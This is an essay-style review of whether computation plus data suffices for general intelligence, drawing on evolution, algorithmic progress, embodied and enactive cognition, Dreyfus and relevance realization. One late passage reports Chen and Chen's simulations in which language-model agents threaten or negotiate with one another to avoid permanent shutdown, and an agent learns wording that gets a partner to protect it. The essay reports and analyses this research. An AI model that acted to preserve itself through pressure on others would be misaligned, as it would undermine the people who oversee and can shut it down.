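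The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections in response to experience, rather than a finished network like a trained model. These rules can still produce a lot of innate structure. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth. The genome is too small to hold a large number of innate facts, but it could hold a very good learning rule, just as the code for training a language model takes up a tiny fraction of the space of the model it produces.

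Evolution is more like AI research than like pretraining. Researchers try many designs and learning methods and keep those that produce better models. Similarly, evolution kept the genes of animals that had more surviving offspring, but the brain connections each animal formed during its life were lost when it died. Pretraining adjusts one model's weights, and the model keeps those changes, so describing evolution as pretraining is misleading.

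The reply refutes the claim that a blank learner can acquire language from 42 million words, because no child is a blank learner. In terms of skill-acquisition efficiency, evolution's contribution belongs with the child's priors. But the reply does little to explain how children learn so quickly, because it attributes the learning rule to evolution without describing the rule.

To explain more, the reply that evolution was a long training run would have to predict which things people learn quickly. The simplest version predicts fast learning on ancient tasks, such as recognising faces, and slow learning on recent ones. Reading fits this prediction, since children need years of teaching to do it well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't fit, because our ancestors never played anything like them, yet hundreds of ordinary people worked out the rules of new ones on the spot. Evolution may have produced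 a general ability to explore and form hypotheses, but the explanation would then have to describe that ability, because an engineer couldn't build it knowing only that it came from a long training run.

### Better methods as a third input

Machines also owe much of their progress to better learning methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithms as one of three inputs, alongside computing power and data. It notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less computing power to train it. Kaplan, whose 2020 work did much to establish the case for scale, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir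 Nesov noted on the forum page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that a few of the strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

Some algorithmic progress is as mundane as fixing a mistake. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an error in the original scaling laws led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers corrected it in 2022, when Chinchilla outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same computing power. According to the same source, the transformer, which replaced earlier network designs in 2017 and 2018, brought a huge gain, and its advantage grows with scale.

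*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale and estimates that, overall, algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers can match a given model two years later with one thirty-sixth of the computing power. Estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites earlier work that found threefold yearly gains in pretraining up to 2023, and calculates yearly gains of 16- to 60-fold from 2023 to 2025 when later training stages are included.

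The share of progress that comes from algorithms depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Because gains in computing power and efficiency multiply, it is natural to compare their contributions using logarithms. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would then account for 41 per cent of the combined growth, a sixfold gain for 53 per cent and a 60-fold gain for 72 per cent.

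Even algorithms and data are hard to separate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text collections cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in text came from more careful selection, for instance by training a program to predict which pages would help a model most. A measure like Ho and colleagues' counts such gains as algorithmic efficiency, though an engineer might equally attribute them to better data.

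Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same problem with a made-up example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Nobody can say how much of the fourfold gain came from the technique and how much from the scale.

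All these estimates are of computing power, not of how many words a model needs. A method can cut the number of operations to a sixth and still require trillions of words, so rapid algorithmic progress does not mean that machines are getting closer to learning from as little data as a child does.

The engineering reading is hard to defend if "today's methods" means the exact methods of 2026, since getting this far required constant improvements in method. Its defenders can include future improvements of the same kind, which are reasonable to expect given the record so far. But the reading then becomes a prediction about what researchers will discover, which a scaling law fitted to one method cannot support. A direct test of how much the improvements matter would be to train a model using 2022 methods with the computing power and amount of text available in 2026, and measure how far it falls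 short of 2026 models.

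## What the body contributes to thought

Children learn by crawling, grasping and dropping things as well as by listening, while a language model learns mostly from text that other people wrote. Supporters of embodied cognition, the family of views that the body's form, senses and movement shape or partly make up thought, think this difference matters. They disagree about why, and make three separate claims:

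- The learning claim is that having a body causes the learning that thought needs. A girl who has stacked blocks knows things about balance that she could not easily have picked up from a description.
- The reuse claim is that the brain systems that control the body and senses also do some of the work of thinking. Understanding the word "kick" might use the part of the brain that moves the leg.
- The constitutive claim is that the body is part of what thinking is. On this view, a man who counts on his fingers does part of the arithmetic with his fingers.

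Suppose an accident paralyses a woman of forty from the neck down. If only the learning claim is true, she should think as well as before, because she has already done the learning. If the reuse claim is true, she should also think as well as before as long as her brain is intact, but damage to the areas that control movement should impair particular thoughts. If the constitutive claim is true, losing the use of her body should change how she thinks.

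Even a change in her thinking would not prove the constitutive claim, because something can cause thought without being part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have raised this objection. People cannot think without oxygen, for example, but nobody concludes that the lungs are part of thinking. A decisive experiment would remove the body while keeping every signal to the brain the same, which nobody can do.

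| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | Consequence for the computation-plus-data thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | people who never had a limb or sense learn the same things without it | text may be too little data, but a robot or simulator could supply more |
| Reuse | people who cannot use a motor or sensory system think equally well about what it does | none, if those systems also compute |
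| Constitutive | thinking stays the same when the body changes | the explanatory reading is wrong if it covers only the brain |

None of the three claims refutes the possibility reading, since a computer can control a robot.

### How words connect to things

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. Harnad's question is about grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for.

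*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument, which built on Searle's Chinese room, applied only to programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, whereas Searle also attacked neural networks. Harnad also thought engineers could solve the grounding problem.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, in which the senses ground a basic set of words and a speaker can then build the rest by combining them. For example, a boy who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes", and pick one out on his first trip to the zoo.

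This solution requires senses but little else from a body. The boy has to see horses but does not have to ride one. The network that Vong and colleagues trained on one child's recordings had no limbs, yet it learned to match the word "ball" to pictures of balls. Harnad's argument, like the proposal to answer Searle by putting the program in a robot, therefore supports the learning claim for the senses but gives little support to the constitutive claim.

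A language model trained only on text has no senses. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. The people who wrote a model's training text had seen horses, so the model's words are connected to horses through those people. But Harnad thinks indirect grounding works only for someone who already has some direct grounding. If he is right, a text-only model lacks the direct grounding it needs, however well it talks. He also distinguishes Turing's test of typed conversation from a harder test in which a machine must match people's physical abilities too.

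### Seeing by moving

The best-known evidence for the learning claim comes from an experiment on ten pairs of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. Most of the kittens lived in the dark except for three hours a day in a kind of carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked in a circle and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same striped walls.

The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface came towards them, and they consistently avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens that were carried did neither at first, but they behaved normally after two days of moving about freely in the light.

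All the kittens had legs and eyes, but the passengers lacked the connection between their own steps and what they saw. The result is good evidence that moving helps an animal learn to use its eyes. But the passengers may also have learned to ignore what they saw because nothing they did affected it. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens who stayed still but watched moving toy cars also learned to avoid the drop, so paying attention may explain some of the effect that Held and Hein credited to walking. Avoiding a drop is also very different from the kind of thinking needed to plan a holiday.

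Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë went further in 2001 with their sensorimotor theory, which holds that seeing consists in knowing how sensory input would change if one moved. One of their main examples is a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita tested on blind people in the late 1960s. A grid of 400 vibrating points reproduced the image from a television camera on their backs. When they controlled the camera themselves, they came to perceive objects in front of them instead of a tickling on their skin. O'Regan and Noë argue that this happened because the vibrations followed the rules of vision. For instance, the pattern grew as the camera moved closer to a cup.

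This theory is a version of the constitutive claim, and it has trouble explaining how a woman lying still can see a flash of lightning that ends before she can move her eyes. O'Regan and Noë can reply that she still knows how the scene would have changed if she had moved. But then her seeing depends on stored knowledge, and moving may only have been how she acquired it, which is the learning claim. A robot could also learn these rules by moving a camera, so the theory does not show that perception is something other than computation.

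### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also came to emphasise movement, through his work in engineering. In the 1980s most researchers had robots build a detailed internal map and plan a route on it before moving. Brooks gave his robots layers of simple behaviours that each connected sensors directly to motors. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and higher layers could override lower ones.

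His group's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices this way. One behaviour drove Herbert up to anything shaped like a can and stopped it there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the driving behaviour, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of remembering what it saw.

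Herbert shows that a body in the right surroundings can save a lot of internal work, and that an observer may see a plan where there is none. It does not show that thought in general works like this. Someone in Leeds choosing a hotel in Lisbon can't look at Lisbon, so she has to rely on something stored in her head or on a screen. Brooks was also arguing against one way of organising computation, not against computation itself, since each of Herbert's layers ran on a processor.

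### Moving the hand while understanding a sentence

For years, supporters of the reuse claim relied on an experiment that Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. People read sentences and moved a hand to a button to confirm that each one made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). If understanding the first sentence involves mentally simulating the pen's approach, people should confirm it faster when the button is close to their body than when it is far away.

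With 35 people, Glenberg and Kaschak found an effect of 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of 1,766. Later studies had mixed results. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, then ran a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg was also on the team. They published their methods and predictions in advance, and decided that they would treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. After exclusions they had results from 1,278 people. These are the average times before native English speakers began to move their hands:

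| Sentence | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Movement away from the listener | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The average is 1,935 milliseconds when the directions match and 1,935 when they do not. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* objects that the procedure was complicated, because people heard the sentences instead of reading them and a coloured square told them which way to move on each trial. It also points out that the results in almost every laboratory have two peaks, as if matching directions helped some people and hindered others, and the two effects cancelled out. This may be true, but Glenberg and Kaschak had predicted that matching would help. A theory that allows either result is much harder to test, unless it can also predict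 which people will be helped and which will be hindered.

Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines this kind of experiment but not all the evidence for the reuse claim. Brain scans, for example, show activity in motor areas when people hear words for actions. But that activity could be a side effect of understanding, just as people who tap a foot to music could still hear the tune without tapping.

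### Recognising actions without arms

A better way to find out whether motor activity is necessary is to study people who cannot produce it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if people understand an action by silently imitating it, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested whether people need to simulate an action in their own motor system to perceive and interpret it. In eight experiments, people born without arms or with severely shortened arms perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people, despite some variation between individuals.

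Seven years later the same two researchers partly changed their minds. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) reports results from eight people born without arms, including the five from an earlier study, and 27 people with typical arms. In one experiment, participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The people born without arms recognised the actions just as early as the others.

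Another experiment reduced the actor to 12 moving dots, one for the head and one for each main joint. Every participant had to name 20 arm actions and 20 other actions, such as walking backwards.

| Median score out of 20 | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with typical arms | 14 | 17 |

The eighth person, who was also born without legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. The people born without arms recognised almost all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in an ordinary video.

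Silent imitation therefore seems to be a backup for hard cases, much as watching a speaker's lips helps people follow speech at a noisy party. This supports a modest form of the reuse claim and counts against the strong form, in which nobody can properly understand an action without imitating it. The group was small, and growing up without arms may have given its members unusually good visual recognition. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think such compensation is unlikely, partly because brain scans show the same network at work in people with and without arms.

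### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is a harder case for the view that language can replace experience, because colour cannot be heard or touched. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues questioned 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind people said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted.

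However, the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two books. Kim and colleagues also asked them to imagine an island with unfamiliar objects, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power. Blind and sighted people made similar guesses about whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Since nobody had seen or heard of these objects, the blind people could not have been repeating memorised facts.

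*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, reports a study in which 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy-tale book than to an instruction manual, and blind people explained that bright colours catch a child's attention. Individual blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people's. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of people in either group.

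Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*. But their knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, blind people who knew the colours of fruit and vegetables did not use colour to group them.

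Blind people can learn how colour works from conversation, and they mostly miss details that nobody bothers to mention. This is strong evidence against the idea that people must learn each concept through the corresponding sense. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a blind person can still use touch, hearing and a body to learn what objects are and what people do with them.

### Comparing people's and models' ratings of words

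Researchers can use language models to study what someone could learn from words without any senses. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two earlier surveys, which had 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings covered general features, such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

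Xu and colleagues counted a model as matching people on a feature unless they found evidence that it agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | pleasantness, size, excitement | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Sensory | smell, touch, sight | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Movement | hand, foot, torso | 2 of 20 | 10% |

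GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on sensory and movement features. It had learned from images as well as text, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had learned only from text. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between features. The same relationship explained 26 per cent of the variation when Google's Gemini, which also learned from images, was compared with its text-only predecessor, PaLM.

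Images probably helped, since the gains were largest where one would expect images to help. But OpenAI changed much else between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody outside the company can separate the causes. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text, but it is unclear whether that is right, so its estimates of colourfulness are uncertain evidence of what text alone can teach.

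Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the poor results on movement. The first is that people may seldom describe their movements in words. Novelists, for example, rarely mention which muscles a character uses to sit down. The second is that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is correct, the right data would close the gap without a body.

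A later experiment supports the first explanation. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained a small OpenAI model further on people's ratings of 2,358 words. They measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words are similar. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words. These ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

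The model never got a body, so the lack of one cannot explain why its ratings had been so far from people's. But the correct answers came from people with bodies, and the model may have learned only how people fill in this questionnaire. When Wu and colleagues trained it on similar information written as questions and answers, its ratings barely improved.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words. When the models rated words on 14 features, such as emotion and colour, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, close to the estimated maximum of 0.87, and larger models did better. When the models had to list whatever came to mind for a word like "justice", no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against a maximum of about 0.97, and larger models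 did no better. All the models listed more related words and fewer feelings than people did.

So the models can largely identify which words people connect with feelings, but they do not bring up those feelings unprompted. This difference is evidence against treating a language model as a model of the human mind. It does not clearly show a lack of ability, because a person can reason well about justice without thinking of the same things as other people. Part of the difference seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since models without that training were moderately closer to people.

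### The coffee test

Rating how much the hand is involved in "pour" is a different ability from pouring. Most definitions of AGI, including those of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues, require only abilities like the first. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) also requires the control of movement. ARC Prize's requirement that a system can acquire any human skill would, taken literally, include physical skills such as tying shoelaces.

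The best-known physical test for general intelligence comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out how to use the owner's coffee maker. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists it among the tests researchers have proposed.

The coffee test is a poor requirement for intelligence, because the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have passed it for most of his adult life. It is more useful as evidence that a machine has certain abilities, because a kitchen contains things nobody designed for a test, such as a jammed drawer or a jar of gravy granules that looks like coffee. An examiner could test the mental part separately by letting the machine watch through a camera and direct a person who does only what it says. A language model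 might do well at this version without being able to handle the objects itself.

Robots made visible progress on household work in late 2026. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that they were only now mastering how to fold a single towel, a task that had proved harder for them than a backflip. In October, one company said that its robot could load washing machines, fold towels and chop vegetables, according to *Meet Taku* (ABC News, 2026). *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, Reuters, 2026) reported that a San Francisco company was offering to clean homes with humanoid robots. Another household robot, Voxel, was launched by its maker as only "semi-autonomous", according to *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel* (Eberhardt, 2026).

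The demonstration closest to Wozniak's test came on 5 December. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a video in which a robot cooks a burger from start to finish in one continuous take and then cleans up. The company sped up the video to as much as four times normal speed. The video shows that the robot succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts failed or how the robot would cope in a stranger's kitchen.

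Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple's HALO system for robots, trained in 1,000 virtual homes, succeeded 91 per cent of the time in real homes that were new to it. But errors add up over a long job. If making coffee took eight steps and a robot succeeded at each one 91 per cent of the time, it would complete all eight without a mistake only 47 per cent of the time.

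Apple's result also suggests that a simulated body can supply much of the experience that a machine needs, according to the learning claim. Other companies collect that experience from people. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day operating a robot by remote control as it repeatedly pours a cup of coffee. Companies would not need to pay for this work if text contained enough information about pouring.

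## The enactive view that intelligence belongs to living agents

According to enactive theory, cognition is the activity of a living, self-maintaining agent for which things matter. A robot that pours coffee doesn't benefit from the coffee or suffer if the pot runs dry, and on this view that matters more than whether the robot has hands. The theory therefore implies that a bacterium has a simple kind of cognition, while even the most capable language model has none.

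Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) notes that the book left out most of the biology Varela had worked on with Humberto Maturana in the 1970s. Thompson's *Mind in life* (2007) made that biology central. O'Regan and Noë also call their sensorimotor theory enactive, but Froese and Ziemke object that it does not explain why anything matters to the creature that moves and sees.

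### A bacterium and a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random direction, and sets off again. It compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the amount is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient as a widely accepted model case of agency.

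Enactivists start from the fact that a bacterium makes itself. Its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. People make a factory robot's parts, and it remains the same robot when switched off, whereas a cell that stops working soon stops being a cell. The cell is thus an individual that exists through its own activity. Varela later defined a broader property, autonomy, which covers any network of processes that sustain one another and form a unit, such as a nervous system. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

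The bacterium's existence is also precarious, because it falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and materials. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that this precariousness is what first makes things good or bad for an organism. But precariousness alone gives only a crude standard, by which everything that doesn't kill the bacterium is equally good.

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, the ability to detect a dangerous trend and act before it is too late. Suppose a cell has 50 units of energy, is losing 5 a minute, and dies if it falls below 20. A cell that merely tolerates the loss will die in just over six minutes. An adaptive cell detects the fall and changes how it swims while it still has time. With adaptivity, conditions can be better or worse for the cell as well as fatal or survivable.

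Sense-making is the result. A sugar molecule has no significance by itself, but it is food for a cell that needs it and can use it. The cell treats parts of its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation, and so has what enactivists call a world of significance. According to Froese and Ziemke, Thompson's final step is to identify sense-making with cognition.

*E. coli* fits this account less well than it seems to. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that the bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can barely digest, and that mutants unable to use a sugar still swim towards it. Their receptors detect the chemical itself, whether or not the cell gets energy from it. A biologist can explain this by saying that swimming towards sugar helped the cell's ancestors. Froese and Ziemke can't use that explanation, because they want to identify living agents by their present organisation,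 not their history. Bacteria can also steer by changes in their own energy supply, which is a better example of sense-making.

### The argument against computation plus data

Applied to machines, the theory gives this argument:

1. Intelligence requires that things matter to the agent.
2. Things matter only to a system that must keep itself going.
3. A program does not have to keep itself going, and people assign its goals from outside.
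4. So a program is not intelligent, however well it performs.

| Premise | Reading it attacks | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Things must matter to the agent | explanatory, if computation over data cannot make anything matter | the possibility reading |
| They matter only to a self-maintaining system | explanatory, because the same computation could occur with or without a life to maintain | the view that living things also compute |
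| People assign a program's goals | engineering, if AGI requires intelligence in the enactive sense | future machines that maintain themselves |

A functionalist can accept that things must matter to an intelligent agent and add that mattering is a functional role, which a program's states could play. The argument also counts against the possibility reading only if a machine with nothing at stake would perform worse than a person. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it would.

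### Dreyfus on skill, background and relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the usual method of the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart later argued that rules are mainly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road and may be unable to state any rule.

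Dreyfus also thought that people understand particular facts against a background of habits and practices that nobody could list in full. A customer who hears that the kitchen has closed knows she can't have soup but might still get a coffee. A programmer could write a rule for this, but would then have to specify when it applies, since it would fail if the kitchen had closed because the café was on fire.

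This leads to the problem of relevance. A bus driver who hears a bang checks the tyres and the passengers and ignores the advertisements. A program that checks every fact for relevance wastes time on the advertisements. In his later work, which *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) discusses, Dreyfus argues that an agent's body, goals and needs select what stands out. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and the agent's needs determine which similarities matter.

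Many of Dreyfus's predictions failed. He thought programmers could capture only part of what it takes to play chess or Go or to prove difficult theorems, and that digital computers could not translate ordinary language or solve riddles at all. Computers now do all of these things, and they beat the best human players at chess and Go.

He was more successful as a critic of the method. Machine translation improved greatly once developers stopped writing grammar rules and trained networks on examples, which fits his account of skill. But in the 1992 edition of his book he also doubted networks, arguing that a network left to learn from its own experience would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Language models have none of these, but they still usually pick out the similarities that a person would.

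Dreyfus, who died in 2017, could have replied that people with bodies and needs wrote the training text and had already decided what was worth mentioning. That may well be true, but it means a machine can acquire a sense of relevance from data, as defenders of the engineering reading would hope.

The remaining part of his argument concerns situations that inherited relevance doesn't cover. The best models can work out what matters in the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without explanation, but those games are far simpler and more predictable than a bus journey.

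### Is finding what is relevant computable?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that success in such games could never be enough. They distinguish small worlds, where someone has defined every problem precisely, from the large world in which organisms live, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and problems are often unclear. They use "relevance realization" to mean turning an ill-defined situation into a solvable problem.

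Suppose a walker's bootlace snaps on a mountain. She might replace it with the drawstring of her hood, a phone cable or a strip of bark. Nobody could have listed every possible bootlace beforehand, and the candidates have little in common except that they would help her now. Once she has used the drawstring, her hood no longer closes, so the clouds matter more than they did. Jaeger and colleagues describe this kind of change as a continuing interaction between an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it. Their argument that no algorithm could do the same runs roughly as follows:

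1. In a large world, nobody can specify in advance all the features that might be relevant.
2. An algorithm works only inside a frame, which fixes the possible situations, actions and goals.
3. If a second algorithm chooses the frame, it needs a frame of its own, and so on for ever.
4. Organisms do find what is relevant.
5. So they do not do it by running an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a programmer who supplies several frames and a rule for choosing among them has only supplied one larger frame. They make the same objection to reinforcement learning, because someone outside the system has to provide the target.

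The regress is less damaging than it looks, because it would apply to organisms too if they had to use an earlier frame to choose each new one. They avoid it because they begin with senses, reflexes and needs that evolution supplied, and revise what they attend to as they go. A machine could begin with what its training supplied and do the same. If that counts as staying inside one large frame, Jaeger and colleagues need to explain why a brain, which also works with a fixed set of senses and physical laws, does not stay inside one.

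An algorithm also doesn't need a list of everything it will encounter. A language model can respond to a sentence about phone cables and bootlaces that nobody has written before. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the model handles only the words and not the mountain, but that objection is about meaning and doesn't show that anything is uncomputable. They don't identify a task at which every program must sometimes fail, as Turing did. They suggest, citing Gödel's theorem, that if mathematics resists complete formalisation, it is no surprise that the large world does too. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns what follows from axioms.

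They also accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, though never capture it completely. If the imitation could be good enough to match human performance, their objection would apply only to the explanatory reading, not to the possibility reading.

Other researchers accept much of the same theory without rejecting computation. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information, so that a system can focus on what its task requires. The task is given in advance, so the paper doesn't answer Jaeger and colleagues' question about where goals come from. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) starts from the enactivist idea that all living things have cognition, but treats bacterial cognition as information processing.

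### Language models and linguistic agency

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) use enactive theory to challenge claims that language models have mastered human language. They think these claims wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. A transcript of a couple's argument, for example, leaves out the tone, the slammed door and the possibility that one of them will move out tomorrow.

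In their view, language is something people do together, and it has three features that language models lack. It is embodied, since people speak with faces, hands and voices; participatory, since speakers continually adjust to one another; and precarious, since a conversation can break down and the speakers have something to lose. One of their examples is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use to get past moderation software, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invented these words because they risked losing their posts or accounts, a risk not faced by a model that learns the words afterwards.

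Birhane and McGann conclude that current language models cannot be linguistic agents in the way people are. This claim is narrower than saying the models are unintelligent, and it is easier to defend. *Transforming Agency* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It holds that an agent must be a self-sustaining individual, have its own norms and be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings, and it classes language models as linguistic automata.

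*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) turns Birhane and McGann's three features into checkable criteria. A "no" in the table can mean that a system only partly meets a criterion.

| System | Embodiment | Participation | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps no memory | no | no | no |
| Personal assistant with lasting memory | no | yes | no |
| Robot that carries out tasks | yes | no | no |
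| Agent that regulates its own energy or similar needs | yes | no | yes |
| DECIDE-SIM, a group of four language-model agents | yes | yes | yes |

In DECIDE-SIM, each agent's power falls every turn, and an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently. The agents can negotiate, threaten and transfer power to one another. Chen and Chen judge that DECIDE-SIM and five other existing systems meet all three criteria.

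They also built an agent that learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. When damage to its simulated body lasted, the agent's choice of words affected its survival. When the experimenters reset the body, the words still influenced the partner but no longer affected the agent's survival. The comparison shows that the link between speech and survival has an effect within the system, but not that survival matters to the agent, because the programmers wrote the rule that makes the body wear out. They could make the agent immortal by deleting that rule, which nobody can do for a bacterium.

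### What an enactive machine would need

Froese and Ziemke had discussed a simpler version of this problem. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had imagined a robot that moves around a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. They counted the robot as cognitive if it used what it sensed to meet those conditions. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could also require the robot to stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, though it would make no difference to the robot. Falling off might break the robot, but it does not rebuild itself in either case.

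Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements for enactive AI. The system must generate its own identity, as a cell does, and it must actively regulate its interactions with the world to stay within the limits it can survive. Engineers can already study regulation alone by imposing those limits from outside. Self-generation is so much harder that Froese and Ziemke call it the "hard problem" of enactive AI. An engineer who designs an agent directly, or evolves it from a population of designs, has already given it an identity, so the engineer would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself, perhaps using chemistry.

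Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Rafiee take a less demanding view. They find that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, overlaps with enactive theory but is not equivalent to it.

| Enactive idea | What reinforcement learning shares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | the agent gathers its own data by acting | the full role of bodily skill and of the agent's own standards |
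| Action and perception as one activity | some systems learn how their actions will change what they sense | most still perceive first and act afterwards |
| Autonomy | the agent judges behaviour by its later consequences | people still define the reward |
| Embodiment | some robots' bodies make control easier | designers usually treat the body as a detail |

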